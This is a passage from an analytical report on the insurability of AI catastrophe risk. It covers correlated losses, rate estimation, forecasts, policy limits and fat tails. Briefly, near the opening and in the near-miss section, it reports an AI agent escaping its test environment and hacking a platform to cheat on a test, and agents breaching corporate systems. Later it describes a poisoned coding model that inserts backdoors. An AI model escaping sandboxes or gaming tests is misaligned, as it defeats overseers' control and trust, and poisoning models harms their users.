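Their failures are probably also related. Developers use similar training methods, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and face the same courts. In July 2026, according to Laux and colleagues, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Anthropic has admitted to similar incidents with several of its models. These similarities are a reason to doubt that five developers would be five independent risks, though they don't give a value for ρ.

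### Spreading AI losses among other risks

Insurers can reply that they don't need a large pool of AI developers because they already cover many other risks. As Berliner argued, a risk that differs from the rest of the portfolio can still make an insurer more stable relative to its premium income.

The arithmetic partly supports them. A reinsurer's yearly results might have a standard deviation of $2 billion because of storms and earthquakes. The full Case A layer for one developer has a standard deviation of about $900 million. If AI losses are independent of storms and earthquakes, the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 0.9²), or $2.19 billion. The AI layer therefore adds $190 million to the reinsurer's standard deviation, not $900 million.

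Taking a small share works much better. If the reinsurer accepts 5% of the layer, it can lose at most $450 million. This share has a standard deviation of $45 million on its own, but it raises the standard deviation of the whole portfolio by only about $500,000. Twenty such reinsurers could cover the layer. Even if all five developers used up their layers in one year, each reinsurer would pay $2.25 billion, a serious loss that would not necessarily bankrupt a large company.

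Diversification can work in Case A despite the very small number of policyholders, if each reinsurer's share is small relative to its capital. It does not work in Case C, where a 5% share of a $10 trillion pandemic loss is still $500 billion. Diversification can also fail when losses are very fat-tailed, even if they are independent.

Case A also depends on AI losses staying unrelated to the reinsurer's other losses in the worst years. A single event can cause claims in many lines of insurance. For Hurricane Katrina, Kousky and Cooke list claims on cargo, floating casinos, workers' compensation, health and life insurance, in addition to those for wind damage. An AI failure could affect at least as many lines, since businesses use the same models in medicine, law, finance and engineering. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, doubts that insurers can rely on spreading policies around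 the world, because AI losses could spread worldwide in a short time. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that a reinsurance broker has the same concern.

A reinsurer can deal with part of this by adding up its possible AI losses across all its lines of insurance before it takes a share of Case A. Its investments are harder to protect. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it caused an economic slowdown, and the reinsurer's shares and bonds would then lose value just as claims came in.

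Passing the risk to outside investors does not entirely solve the problem of correlated losses. A catastrophe bond pays investors interest unless a specified disaster happens, in which case they lose their money. Part of its appeal was that hurricanes do not depend on the stock market, but Kousky and Cooke note that one such bond missed an interest payment when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

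## Checking whether the probability can be estimated

The calculation for Case A assumed a 1% chance each year that a given frontier developer would use up the $9 billion layer. The insurer's expected loss per developer is then $90 million a year, but it would be $9 million at 0.1% and $900 million at 10%. Berliner's first criterion requires losses to be predictable as well as independent, but insurers have no claims of this kind from which to estimate the rate.

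### What an empty record shows

A record without losses is still evidence. If catastrophic claims arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in t years is

P(no events in t years) = e^(−λt)

If no events occur during a period t, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate λ that would produce no events less than 5% of the time. The probability of no events is e^(−λt), and setting it equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of λ = 2.996/t, or roughly 3/t.

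ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the record for widely used chatbots and agents is about four years long. Four years without a catastrophic claim give an upper bound of 75% a year on the rate of such claims, because even if they averaged three every four years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophic claim.

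An insurer can get a tighter bound by pooling developers. Ten developers with four quiet years each have a combined 40 developer-years, which lowers the bound to 7.5% a year for each. At that rate, the expected loss on one Case A layer is $675 million a year, so the insurer still knows very little about the probability. The calculation also treats careful and reckless developers as the same risk. If developers' failures are related, their combined record is weaker evidence than 40 independent developer-years would be.

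An insurer could start from a guess and update it as data comes in, but after a few years the estimate would still depend mostly on the guess. Suppose one underwriter's initial belief carries as much weight as one event in 100 years of data, which is a rate of 1% a year. After four years without an event, her estimate is 1/104, or 0.96%. A colleague who began with the equivalent of one event in ten years moves from 10% to 1/14, or 7.1%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about seven, though both have seen the same evidence.

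### A risk that changes within the policy year

All of this assumes a constant rate. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy, for example from two hours to 16.

Nobody has shown that the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to task length. If it did, a rate that started the year at 1% would end it at 8% and average about 3.4%. An insurer that set its premium by the first day's risk would collect less than a third of the expected cost of claims.

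Past years would also be weaker evidence of the current risk. If the risk had grown eightfold every year, four years without an event would together carry only as much risk as 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512, or about 1.14, years at the latest year's level. The upper bound for the latest year would rise from 0.75 events to 2.6. The insurer doesn't know whether to correct for growth like this or for better safeguards, which could reduce the risk and make an estimate based on the early years too high.

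One advantage of AI's rapid development is that lessons from use come sooner. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear power plants. They also write that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very little data. That precedent is encouraging, but reactors change slowly enough for an engineer's estimate to stay useful for years.

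### Counting smaller incidents

Since the record contains no catastrophes, an insurer might count lesser failures. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warns against treating these figures as actuarial estimates, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage.

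An entry need not involve a loss. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) classes a government restriction as an AI hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm, although nobody had reported any harm. MIT researchers who analyse the AI Incident Database point out that reporting to it is voluntary, so the sample is biased. They sort the reports with language models, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that these models sometimes invent details.

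Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of how much AI is used. Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on models, which is given double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

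The fall appears in 44 of the 45 versions the team made by leaving out one or two series. The team still calls it a directional finding because it rests on three annual figures. The incident index mixes harms that happened with misuse that companies blocked and unproven accusations. The team also suspects that underreporting is growing, which would make the fall look steeper than it was.

The report's only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's count of moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may have inflated the count, but this comparison comes closest to measuring the same thing on both sides. It covers only one year.

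Even if the 80% fall is real, total incidents nearly quadrupled, and an insurer's claims depend on the total. An insurer that charged each company a fixed premium could have seen claims grow faster than its income even as the technology improved, which is why Trout and colleagues want premiums to be based on usage. The index also weights every incident equally, whatever it cost, and the largest losses seem to be growing. For example, a Minnesota solar company claims in a lawsuit that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

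### Near misses and safety tests

Counting near misses helps less than one might expect in estimating the probability of catastrophe, though they look like a better guide than cases of AI systems inventing refund policies. There are many near misses to count. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that developers' own agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026.

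Suppose an insurer knows of 300 near misses over four years, none of which became a catastrophe. By the same rule as before, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is at most 3/300, or 1%. With 75 near misses a year, that means at most 0.75 catastrophes a year, which is the bound the insurer already had from four years without a catastrophe. The bound would be the same with 3,000 near misses, because the number of near misses cancels out.

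To estimate the probability better, the insurer has to know how close each near miss came to catastrophe. Investigators could work out what stopped an incident and how often that safeguard fails, then multiply the probabilities along the chain of events. This needs detailed reports, which companies have reasons to keep private. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation.

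Testers can repeat safety evaluations as often as they like. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious error, its error rate on such tasks is probably below 0.1%. This is useful for Case B's everyday claims if the tests resemble the agent's real work. But an agent that performs a million tasks a year could still make up to 1,000 serious errors, and the tests don't show whether one of them could cost $1 billion.

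Tests are better at ranking policyholders than at estimating the probability of a loss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models, the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. An insurer could use such results to charge one company twice as much as another, but it would need another source for the base rate.

### Asking forecasters

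Forecasters give probabilities even for events that have never happened. The newest large set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

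An insurer needs a yearly rate. If the rate is constant, a probability P over T years implies

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

The survey took place about 24.5 years before the deadline, so the experts' 62% works out to 3.9% a year. Other forecasts cover different events and deadlines. In early 2025, 135 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 75% for the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. According to Inc. Russia, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, though he describes this as a personal estimate. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI systems used as forecasters in a new project give less than 5% for AI killing about a billion people by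 2050.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | AI malfunction; 100 deaths or $1 billion | 75% before 2032 | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% within three years | 5.4% |
| Superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 70% by 2050 | 4.9% |
| Experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 35% by 2050 | 1.8% |
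| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 5% by 2050 | 0.2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2050 | 0.04% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | Under 5% by 2050 | Under about 0.2% |

An insurer can't use any of these rates directly to set a premium for Case A. The institute's question covers some losses below the threshold for an AI catastrophe and leaves out some above it. A prediction-market question described in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* values each death at $10 million, so 50 deaths would come to $500 million, half the threshold. A $20 billion outage that killed nobody would not count. Forecasters also thought military systems were among the more likely causes, and insurers commonly exclude war. A Case A insurer pays only if the developer is liable, and none of the questions covered liability.

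The Metaculus threshold fits better, and its rate is about five times the experts' rate. Some of that gap may come from the wording, the date or the small group of forecasters. But an insurer's expected loss would still differ about fivefold depending on which forecast it used.

Forecasts can also be hard to reconcile. The 272 experts in the survey mentioned earlier rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if developers and governments did nothing more to prevent it. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) gives the threshold as a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable harm, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the period as five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%, but the researchers warn against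 combining the figures because the categories overlap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that their major harm event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 16%, for an event that would have to kill only 50 people to count. Both panels can be right only if the 18 risks are largely the same few disasters under different names.

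AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of human extinction come from no validated model or method. It does not object to forecasting in general, and a co-author advises the institute's panel. The criticism is strongest for extinction, which no insurer would cover anyway. It is weaker for a $5 billion cyberattack, because forecasters can draw on smaller attacks and learn from their own mistakes.

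The experts' answers fit this pattern. They expect the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a twelvefold difference.

AI forecasters may eventually make such estimates cheaper and more consistent. They already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. Forecasts of an unprecedented event could be consistent and still be wrong, because they could all share the same mistake.

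### Scenarios give the size of a loss

Insurers have a well-tested way to study events that have never happened. Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail and requires most insurers that sell the relevant cover to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that the cloud service is back within a week.

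Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. It would make insurers look for exposures they had overlooked, and the government could compare hundreds of answers to the same question. The terrorism exercise costs the government only $4–7 million a year.

However, the exercise assumes the attack happens, so it doesn't estimate the probability. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The expected loss would be $2.4 billion a year if that happened once in 100 years, and $24 million a year if it happened once in 10,000 years. A better estimate of the damage wouldn't narrow this hundredfold range.

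An insurer can instead start with the premium and work out the probability of a claim at which it would break even. If a developer offers $180 million a year for the Case A layer, and a claim would use up all $9 billion, the insurer breaks even before expenses at a probability of 2% a year. Its underwriters then only have to decide whether the probability is below 2%, which may be easier than estimating its exact value.

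Estimating the probability also requires thinking of the right scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a theoretical paper on combining scenarios with underwriting, argues that even biased scenarios improve an estimate if they keep adding new possibilities. It concedes that blind spots may keep the estimate from reaching the true risk. It also suggests that a misaligned AI system, unlike a flood, may be more likely to do harm in ways that nobody has imagined.

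### Whether ambiguity prevents a price

The economist Frank Knight gave this problem its usual name, "uncertainty", in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used the word for situations too unlike one another to yield a probability, where people have to rely on judgment. He reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from statistics on similar cases.

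Gen Re, a reinsurer, illustrates the distinction with two urns of 20 marbles each. One holds a single amber marble, so the chance of drawing amber is 1/20 and a bet on it can be priced fairly. The other is made of frosted glass and could hold anywhere from zero to 20 amber marbles. Gen Re compares the failure of a widely used foundation model to a draw from the frosted urn, and concludes that insurers should control their exposure by limiting what a policy pays, because they cannot trust any rate.

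One can object that people often put prices on unique events, as bookmakers do when they quote odds on an election. On this view, every bettor has a probability in mind, even if only a hunch, and can work out a price from it.

Daniel Ellsberg, whose urn example Gen Re uses, showed in 1961 why this is too simple. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. If they were acting on a probability for the second urn, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely, which is impossible. They dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse insurer might charge extra to cover an AI catastrophe or refuse to quote.

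For *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros asked American underwriters what they would charge to insure hypothetical risks, including earthquake damage. In the simplest version, experts agreed that the yearly probability was, for example, 1% and that the loss would be $1 million. In other versions the best estimate was the same, but the experts disagreed about the probability, the size of the loss was uncertain, or both. For earthquakes, disagreement about the probability alone raised the average premium by roughly 20–40%. When the size of the loss was uncertain too, the increase was roughly 40–80%.

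In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price fire, flood and hurricane cover under three conditions: experts agreed on one probability, they agreed only on a range, or groups of experts gave precise figures that contradicted one another. The insurers charged more under both ambiguous conditions than when experts agreed on one probability. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge most when the experts contradicted one another, but for fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range.

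AI forecasts seem to contradict each other rather than fall within an agreed range. The median superforecaster gave a 70% probability to a harm event occurring by 2050, while the median member of the public gave the same event 35%.

In both experiments, respondents set a higher price when the probability was ambiguous, but they still set one. However, the questions were hypothetical. Respondents also had a central estimate to start from, and a surcharge of 80% protects an insurer only if that estimate is roughly right. In Case A, the surcharge would raise a premium based on a 1% probability from $90 million to $162 million, before expenses and the cost of capital. That would be enough if the true probability were 1.8%, but not if it were 5%, and forecasts for AI differ by more than that.

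Insurers in Case B can get a usable central estimate for everyday errors from tests and their first few years of claims. For the failure of a shared model, they would have to choose one by judgment, as in Case A. Specialist insurers already sell AI cover on this basis, with low limits that cap what they can lose if they misjudge the probability. Case C has no such protection, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss changes the expected claims by $10 billion a year.

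## Checking whether the largest loss is bounded

Berliner's second criterion requires a maximum possible loss that the insurer can manage. An insurer's loss depends on what its contract promises to pay, which can be a small part of the harm. The insurer can therefore limit its loss even if it cannot estimate how often it will pay and nobody can say how bad the worst AI catastrophe would be.

### Harm, liability and payout

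Suppose an AI model gives bad medical advice in 20 countries and does $40 billion of harm. Because some victims never learn the cause and others cannot prove it, courts order the developer to pay only $12 billion. The developer has the Case A policy, so its insurer pays $9 billion, the most the policy will pay. If the harm and the liability were both ten times as large, the insurer would still pay $9 billion. This cap also keeps the insurer's expected loss finite, however fat-tailed the harm is.

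Liability can fall short of harm because victims need someone they can sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the chatbot company's liability may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer owes anything. Liability can also exceed the harm, because American courts sometimes add punitive damages. First-party cover doesn't depend on liability, because the insurer pays the policyholder's own loss up to the policy limit.

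CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) lists maximum possible loss as one of three Berliner criteria that generative AI fails outright. It also reports that specialist AI policies have limits of at most $25–50 million, while the lawsuits run into billions. This leaves AI companies unable to buy enough cover, but it also limits the insurer's loss. An insurer that sets a $50 million limit pays at most $50 million in damages, even if its policyholder loses a $5 billion lawsuit.

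### A ceiling that needs no probability

Gen Re uses a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies to show how much difference the contract makes. Policyholders pay an average of $15,000 a year, or $150 million in total, and each policy has a $2 million limit. In an ordinary year, about 200 policyholders make claims averaging $250,000, which cost the insurer $50 million.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the policyholders write software with the same AI coding assistant. Attackers poison the assistant's underlying model so that it recommends code containing a backdoor, then use the backdoor against all 4,000 companies at once. The insurer has no record from which to estimate the probability of such an attack, but it knows the most it could pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, or about 53 years of premiums.

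The loss is bounded, but an insurer of this size could not manage it. Gen Re therefore adds a sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the ceiling falls to $400 million. The calculation is

ceiling as a share of premium = (policyholders exposed × limit per policy) / yearly premium

| Limit that applies | Policyholders exposed | Ceiling | Share of a year's premium |
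|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | All 10,000 | $20 billion | 13,333% |
| $2 million | 4,000 users of the assistant | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| $100,000 | All 10,000 | $1 billion | 667% |
| $100,000 | 4,000 users of the assistant | $400 million | 267% |

The insurer can look up each input number or write it into the contract, so the ceiling on the loss holds even when its probability can't be measured, which Knight called uncertainty.

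Policy limits cap what cyber insurers can lose, but forecast losses are far below that cap. The reinsurance broker Howden Re, in *Into the Cyberverse* (2025), estimates that cyber insurers worldwide would collect $15.85 billion in premiums in 2025 for policies with total limits of $1.76 trillion. It estimates that claims in a one-in-200 bad year would be 263% of premium, or about $42 billion, which is 2.4% of the limits. The reinsurer Munich Re found that deliberately extreme malware scenarios would cost more than twice the market's premium but use little of the limits. The CrowdStrike outage cost cyber insurers 4% of a year's premium, according to Howden Re.

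An insurer that held capital against every dollar of its policy limits would have to charge far more than most buyers would pay. Insurers therefore hold capital for the losses their models predict. The ceiling set by the limits is the most they could lose if the models are wrong, and models are more likely to be wrong about a failure that has never happened.

### Lowering the ceiling

A policy limit often applies to each event, so a company attacked three times in a year may be able to collect up to the limit three times. An aggregate limit caps the total for the whole policy period. Without one, attackers who used Gen Re's backdoor on three occasions could cost the insurer $1.2 billion despite the sub-limit, if each occasion counted as a new event.

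A sub-limit for widespread events lets an insurer keep offering $2 million for an attack on a single company, while paying much less when one cause hits many companies. In the industry's model wording, an event is widespread if it affects at least five outside computer systems, though each insurer can choose its own number. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* describes a policy that instead defines such an event as one arising from a single act, and shows the customer what this part of the cover costs. CyberCube estimates that the strictest clauses could reduce American cyber insurers' losses in a one-in-100 bad year by up to 65%, according to Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%*.

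An exclusion works like a sub-limit of zero. Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks, and Trout and colleagues report that AI insurers exclude large outages at model providers. Lloyd's also requires the policies to specify how the parties will attribute an attack to a state. Attribution could be hard if the attackers were using a commercial AI model.

Reinsurers also cap their losses. Most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer receives a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the claims. According to Gen Re, many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) at around 300%, and the cap is rarely above 400%.

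Suppose a reinsurer takes half of Gen Re's book. It receives $75 million in premiums, and its payments are capped at 300% of that, or $225 million. With the sub-limit, the backdoor and an ordinary year's claims together cost up to $450 million. The reinsurer's half of that is $225 million, which equals its cap. Without the sub-limit, the reinsurer would still pay $225 million, but the insurer could owe nearly $8 billion.

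A loss-ratio cap makes the reinsurer safer by leaving the worst losses with the insurer. The same effect appears across the market in Howden Re's model, where insurers and reinsurers share losses about equally up to the one-in-200 year. In worse years, reinsurance starts to run out and insurers' results worsen faster.

### How a cap can fail

A court may count events differently from the company paying the claim. Mondaq's *"Event" Aggregation Wording Considered In Reinsurance Claim* describes a 2026 English case in which an insurer, WRBC, had paid for 174 conferences and other gatherings cancelled because of COVID-19. Its reinsurance had a $1 million deductible for each event. The reinsurers argued that each cancelled conference was a separate event, which would have meant that only 40 of the losses reached the deductible. The High Court decided that the event was the government restriction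 that caused the cancellations, so WRBC could add up its losses within each of seven jurisdictions. The court agreed that the definition the reinsurers had relied on was left over from a 2015 contract.

Adding losses together helped WRBC because it had to exceed a deductible. A claimant that has reached a limit would instead benefit from splitting its losses into more events. A developer that has used up its $9 billion layer would argue that a second group of injuries was a second event, with another $9 billion to claim. So no single definition of "event" will always favour the insurer.

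AI failures leave more room for this argument than lockdowns do, because the event could be the training error, the release of the model or each wrong answer. Trout and colleagues say that the traditional tests, such as whether losses happened close together in time and place, work poorly for digital losses. They suggest that policies state what makes several losses count as one, such as a shared bad dataset. Another possible rule comes from the WRBC ruling, in which the court held that a measure that merely continued earlier restrictions was not a new event. By analogy, a model update that carried over an old fault would not be a new event either.

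Policyholders can also dispute whether a sub-limit applies to them. Trout and colleagues warn that, without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how a deployer set it up. If 400 of the 4,000 companies in Gen Re's example persuade a court that their own security failings caused their losses, they can each claim up to $2 million, while the other 3,600 are still limited to $100,000 each. The maximum total payout then rises from $400 million to $1.16 billion.

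Other AI losses fall under policies that never mention AI, an arrangement insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, mostly in cyber, professional liability, general liability and directors' insurance. These policies have limits, but not the lower ones an insurer would set for AI, and the insurer may leave the policies out when it adds up its exposure. If Gen Re's insurer had also sold each of the 4,000 companies a $1 million professional liability policy that didn't mention AI, its maximum loss could be $4 billion higher.

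Insurers have started to exclude AI from such policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two standard exclusions available since January 2026. One excludes generative AI from cover for bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the other excludes it only from cover for advertising injury. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. But dealing with silent cyber cover took several years, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, and a softening market makes insurers reluctant to exclude AI.

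Broad exclusions can also create new disputes. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers make money by arranging cover, so he has a reason to dislike exclusions. But one insurer, W.R. Berkley, has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording might exclude a claim for a factory accident if the company had used a chatbot to draft its safety manual.

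Legal costs can also take an insurer's loss above the policy limit. Many American general liability policies cover defence costs in addition to the limit, whereas cyber policies usually count them towards it. If 4,000 liability claims each had a $100,000 sub-limit and cost $150,000 to defend, the insurer would pay up to $400 million in damages and another $600 million to lawyers.

The $400 million ceiling also depends on the insurer knowing which companies rely on which suppliers. If 7,000 policyholders used the same software component and the insurer had never asked about it, the ceiling would be $700 million. Gen Re acknowledges this problem and says that without a map of these dependencies, the insurer can rely only on the $1 billion figure for the whole book. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies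 or data sources.

Even the $1 billion figure covers only one line of insurance, and a single AI failure can cause claims in several lines. A reinsurer that caps its losses in every contract could still owe the sum of those caps.

### Who bears the losses above the cap

When a cap works, someone else bears the rest of the loss. If the backdoor did $2 million of damage to each of the 4,000 companies, the insurer would pay $400 million and the companies would bear the other $7.6 billion. A company that thought it had $2 million of cyber cover would receive $100,000.

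Frontier developers already bear most of their own risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance cover, and Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A developer that owed $100 billion might go bankrupt and leave many victims unpaid. CSIS adds that AI companies' contracts limit what they owe their customers, which shifts losses to deployers and then to consumers.

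Governments may end up paying for part of what remains. Trout and colleagues argue that a government is always exposed to such losses because it cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. Some governments make the arrangement explicit, for instance by legally capping nuclear operators' liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether taxpayers should carry the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not provide a clear public good.

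### Applying the criterion to the three cases

Case A meets the criterion if the policy has an aggregate limit. Without one, two catastrophes in a year could cost $18 billion. The limit caps the total payout at $9 billion for one developer and $45 billion for five. Global reinsurance capital was about $790 billion in March 2026, according to the consultancy Cognizant's *From catastrophe cycles to correlated risk* (2026). $45 billion is less than 6% of that, though the same capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else. The insurers would also need to check what other policies they have sold to the developer, because shareholders might sue its directors after a catastrophe, and the directors' insurance would be separate from the $9 billion.

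Insurers may not sell the cover even if the maximum loss is manageable. The Case A layer is 180 times the highest limits in today's specialist market, which are $50 million.

In Case B, whether the largest loss is bounded depends mainly on the sub-limit. If 10,000 deployers each have a $1 million limit, a failure that hits all of them could cost the insurer $10 billion. A $100,000 sub-limit for shared failures reduces that to $1 billion, plus any defence costs outside the limit and any claims under silent policies. In the earlier example, where a faulty update cost 5,000 of these deployers $1 million each, the insurer would pay $500 million instead of $5 billion, and the deployers would bear the other $4.5 billion. Insurers can make Case B meet the criterion, but only by withholding most of the cover for shared failures, which deployers may fear most.

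Case C fails because it has no limit, so the insurer must pay all the direct losses. A $10 trillion pandemic would cost nearly 13 times the world's reinsurance capital. Adding a limit would solve the insurer's problem, but it would leave the losses Case C is meant to cover, those above the limit, uninsured.

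## Testing the claim that fat tails make a premium impossible

A premium has to cover the expected loss, so no premium would be high enough if the expected loss were infinite. This can happen even though every actual loss is finite, if the chance of a loss falls slowly enough as its size grows. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used related mathematics, in what he called the dismal theorem, to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fail for climate change. If AI catastrophes have the same kind of tail, this reasoning would seem to rule out a premium even for Case A.

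### Adding up a fat tail

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose an AI catastrophe has happened, so the loss L is at least $1 billion. Measured in billions of dollars, the chance that it exceeds x is

P(L > x) = x^(−α), for x of 1 or more

The tail index α determines how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is a hundredth as likely if α is 2, a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a third as likely if α is 0.5.

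Such a tail is much fatter than that of the normal distribution, or bell curve. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a normally distributed quantity is more than three standard deviations above its mean only 0.13% of the time. For a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the figure is about 1.5%. Pindyck (2010) explains in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that a Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if α is above 2 and a finite mean only if α is above 1. A comparison in standard deviations is therefore impossible when α is 2 or less.

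To see why the mean becomes infinite, divide the insurer's layer into thin slices. The insurer pays the slice at height x only if the loss exceeds x, so its expected payment is the sum of those chances over the whole layer. For a layer from $1 billion to B billion, that gives

expected payment = ∫ x^(−α) dx from 1 to B = (B^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

When α is exactly 1, the integral is ln B. As B grows without limit, the expected payment approaches 1/(α − 1) billion dollars if α is above 1, but keeps growing if α is 1 or less.

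| Tail index α | Chance that a catastrophe exceeds $10 billion | Expected payment, $1–10 billion (Case A) | Expected payment, $1 billion to $100 trillion | Expected payment, no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 10% | $2.3 billion | $11.5 billion | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 32% | $4.3 billion | $630 billion | Infinite |

With α = 1, the part of the loss between $10 billion and $100 billion adds as much to the average as the part between $1 billion and $10 billion, because the range is ten times as wide but the insurer is a tenth as likely to pay any given dollar in it. Each further tenfold step adds another $2.3 billion, so the total grows without limit. With α = 0.5, each step adds about three times as much as the one before, and nearly all of the expected payment comes from extremely rare catastrophes.

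These averages assume that a catastrophe has happened. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the expected loss on its Case A policy is $9 million, $23 million or $43 million a year, depending on α. (The earlier figure of $90 million was higher because it assumed a 1% chance of using up the whole layer.) For Case A, uncertainty about the tail is therefore a smaller problem than uncertainty about the frequency. The expected loss varies less than fivefold between an α of 2 and an α of 0.5, but it varies a hundredfold if the annual chance of a catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

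The ranking reverses if the layer extends to $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output. The expected payment at α = 0.5 is then about 630 times the expected payment at α = 2.

### Averages that a claims record would not reveal

An insurer could be in trouble even if the mean loss were finite. With α = 1.1, the average catastrophe costs $11 billion, but $4 billion of that average comes from the part of losses above $10 trillion. Only about one catastrophe in 25,000 is that large.

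Suppose an insurer had records of 100 catastrophes from this distribution. The largest would typically have cost about $90 billion. If no loss could exceed that amount, the average would be $4.6 billion, so an insurer that relied on its records would probably charge less than half of what it needed, yet it would appear profitable for a very long time.

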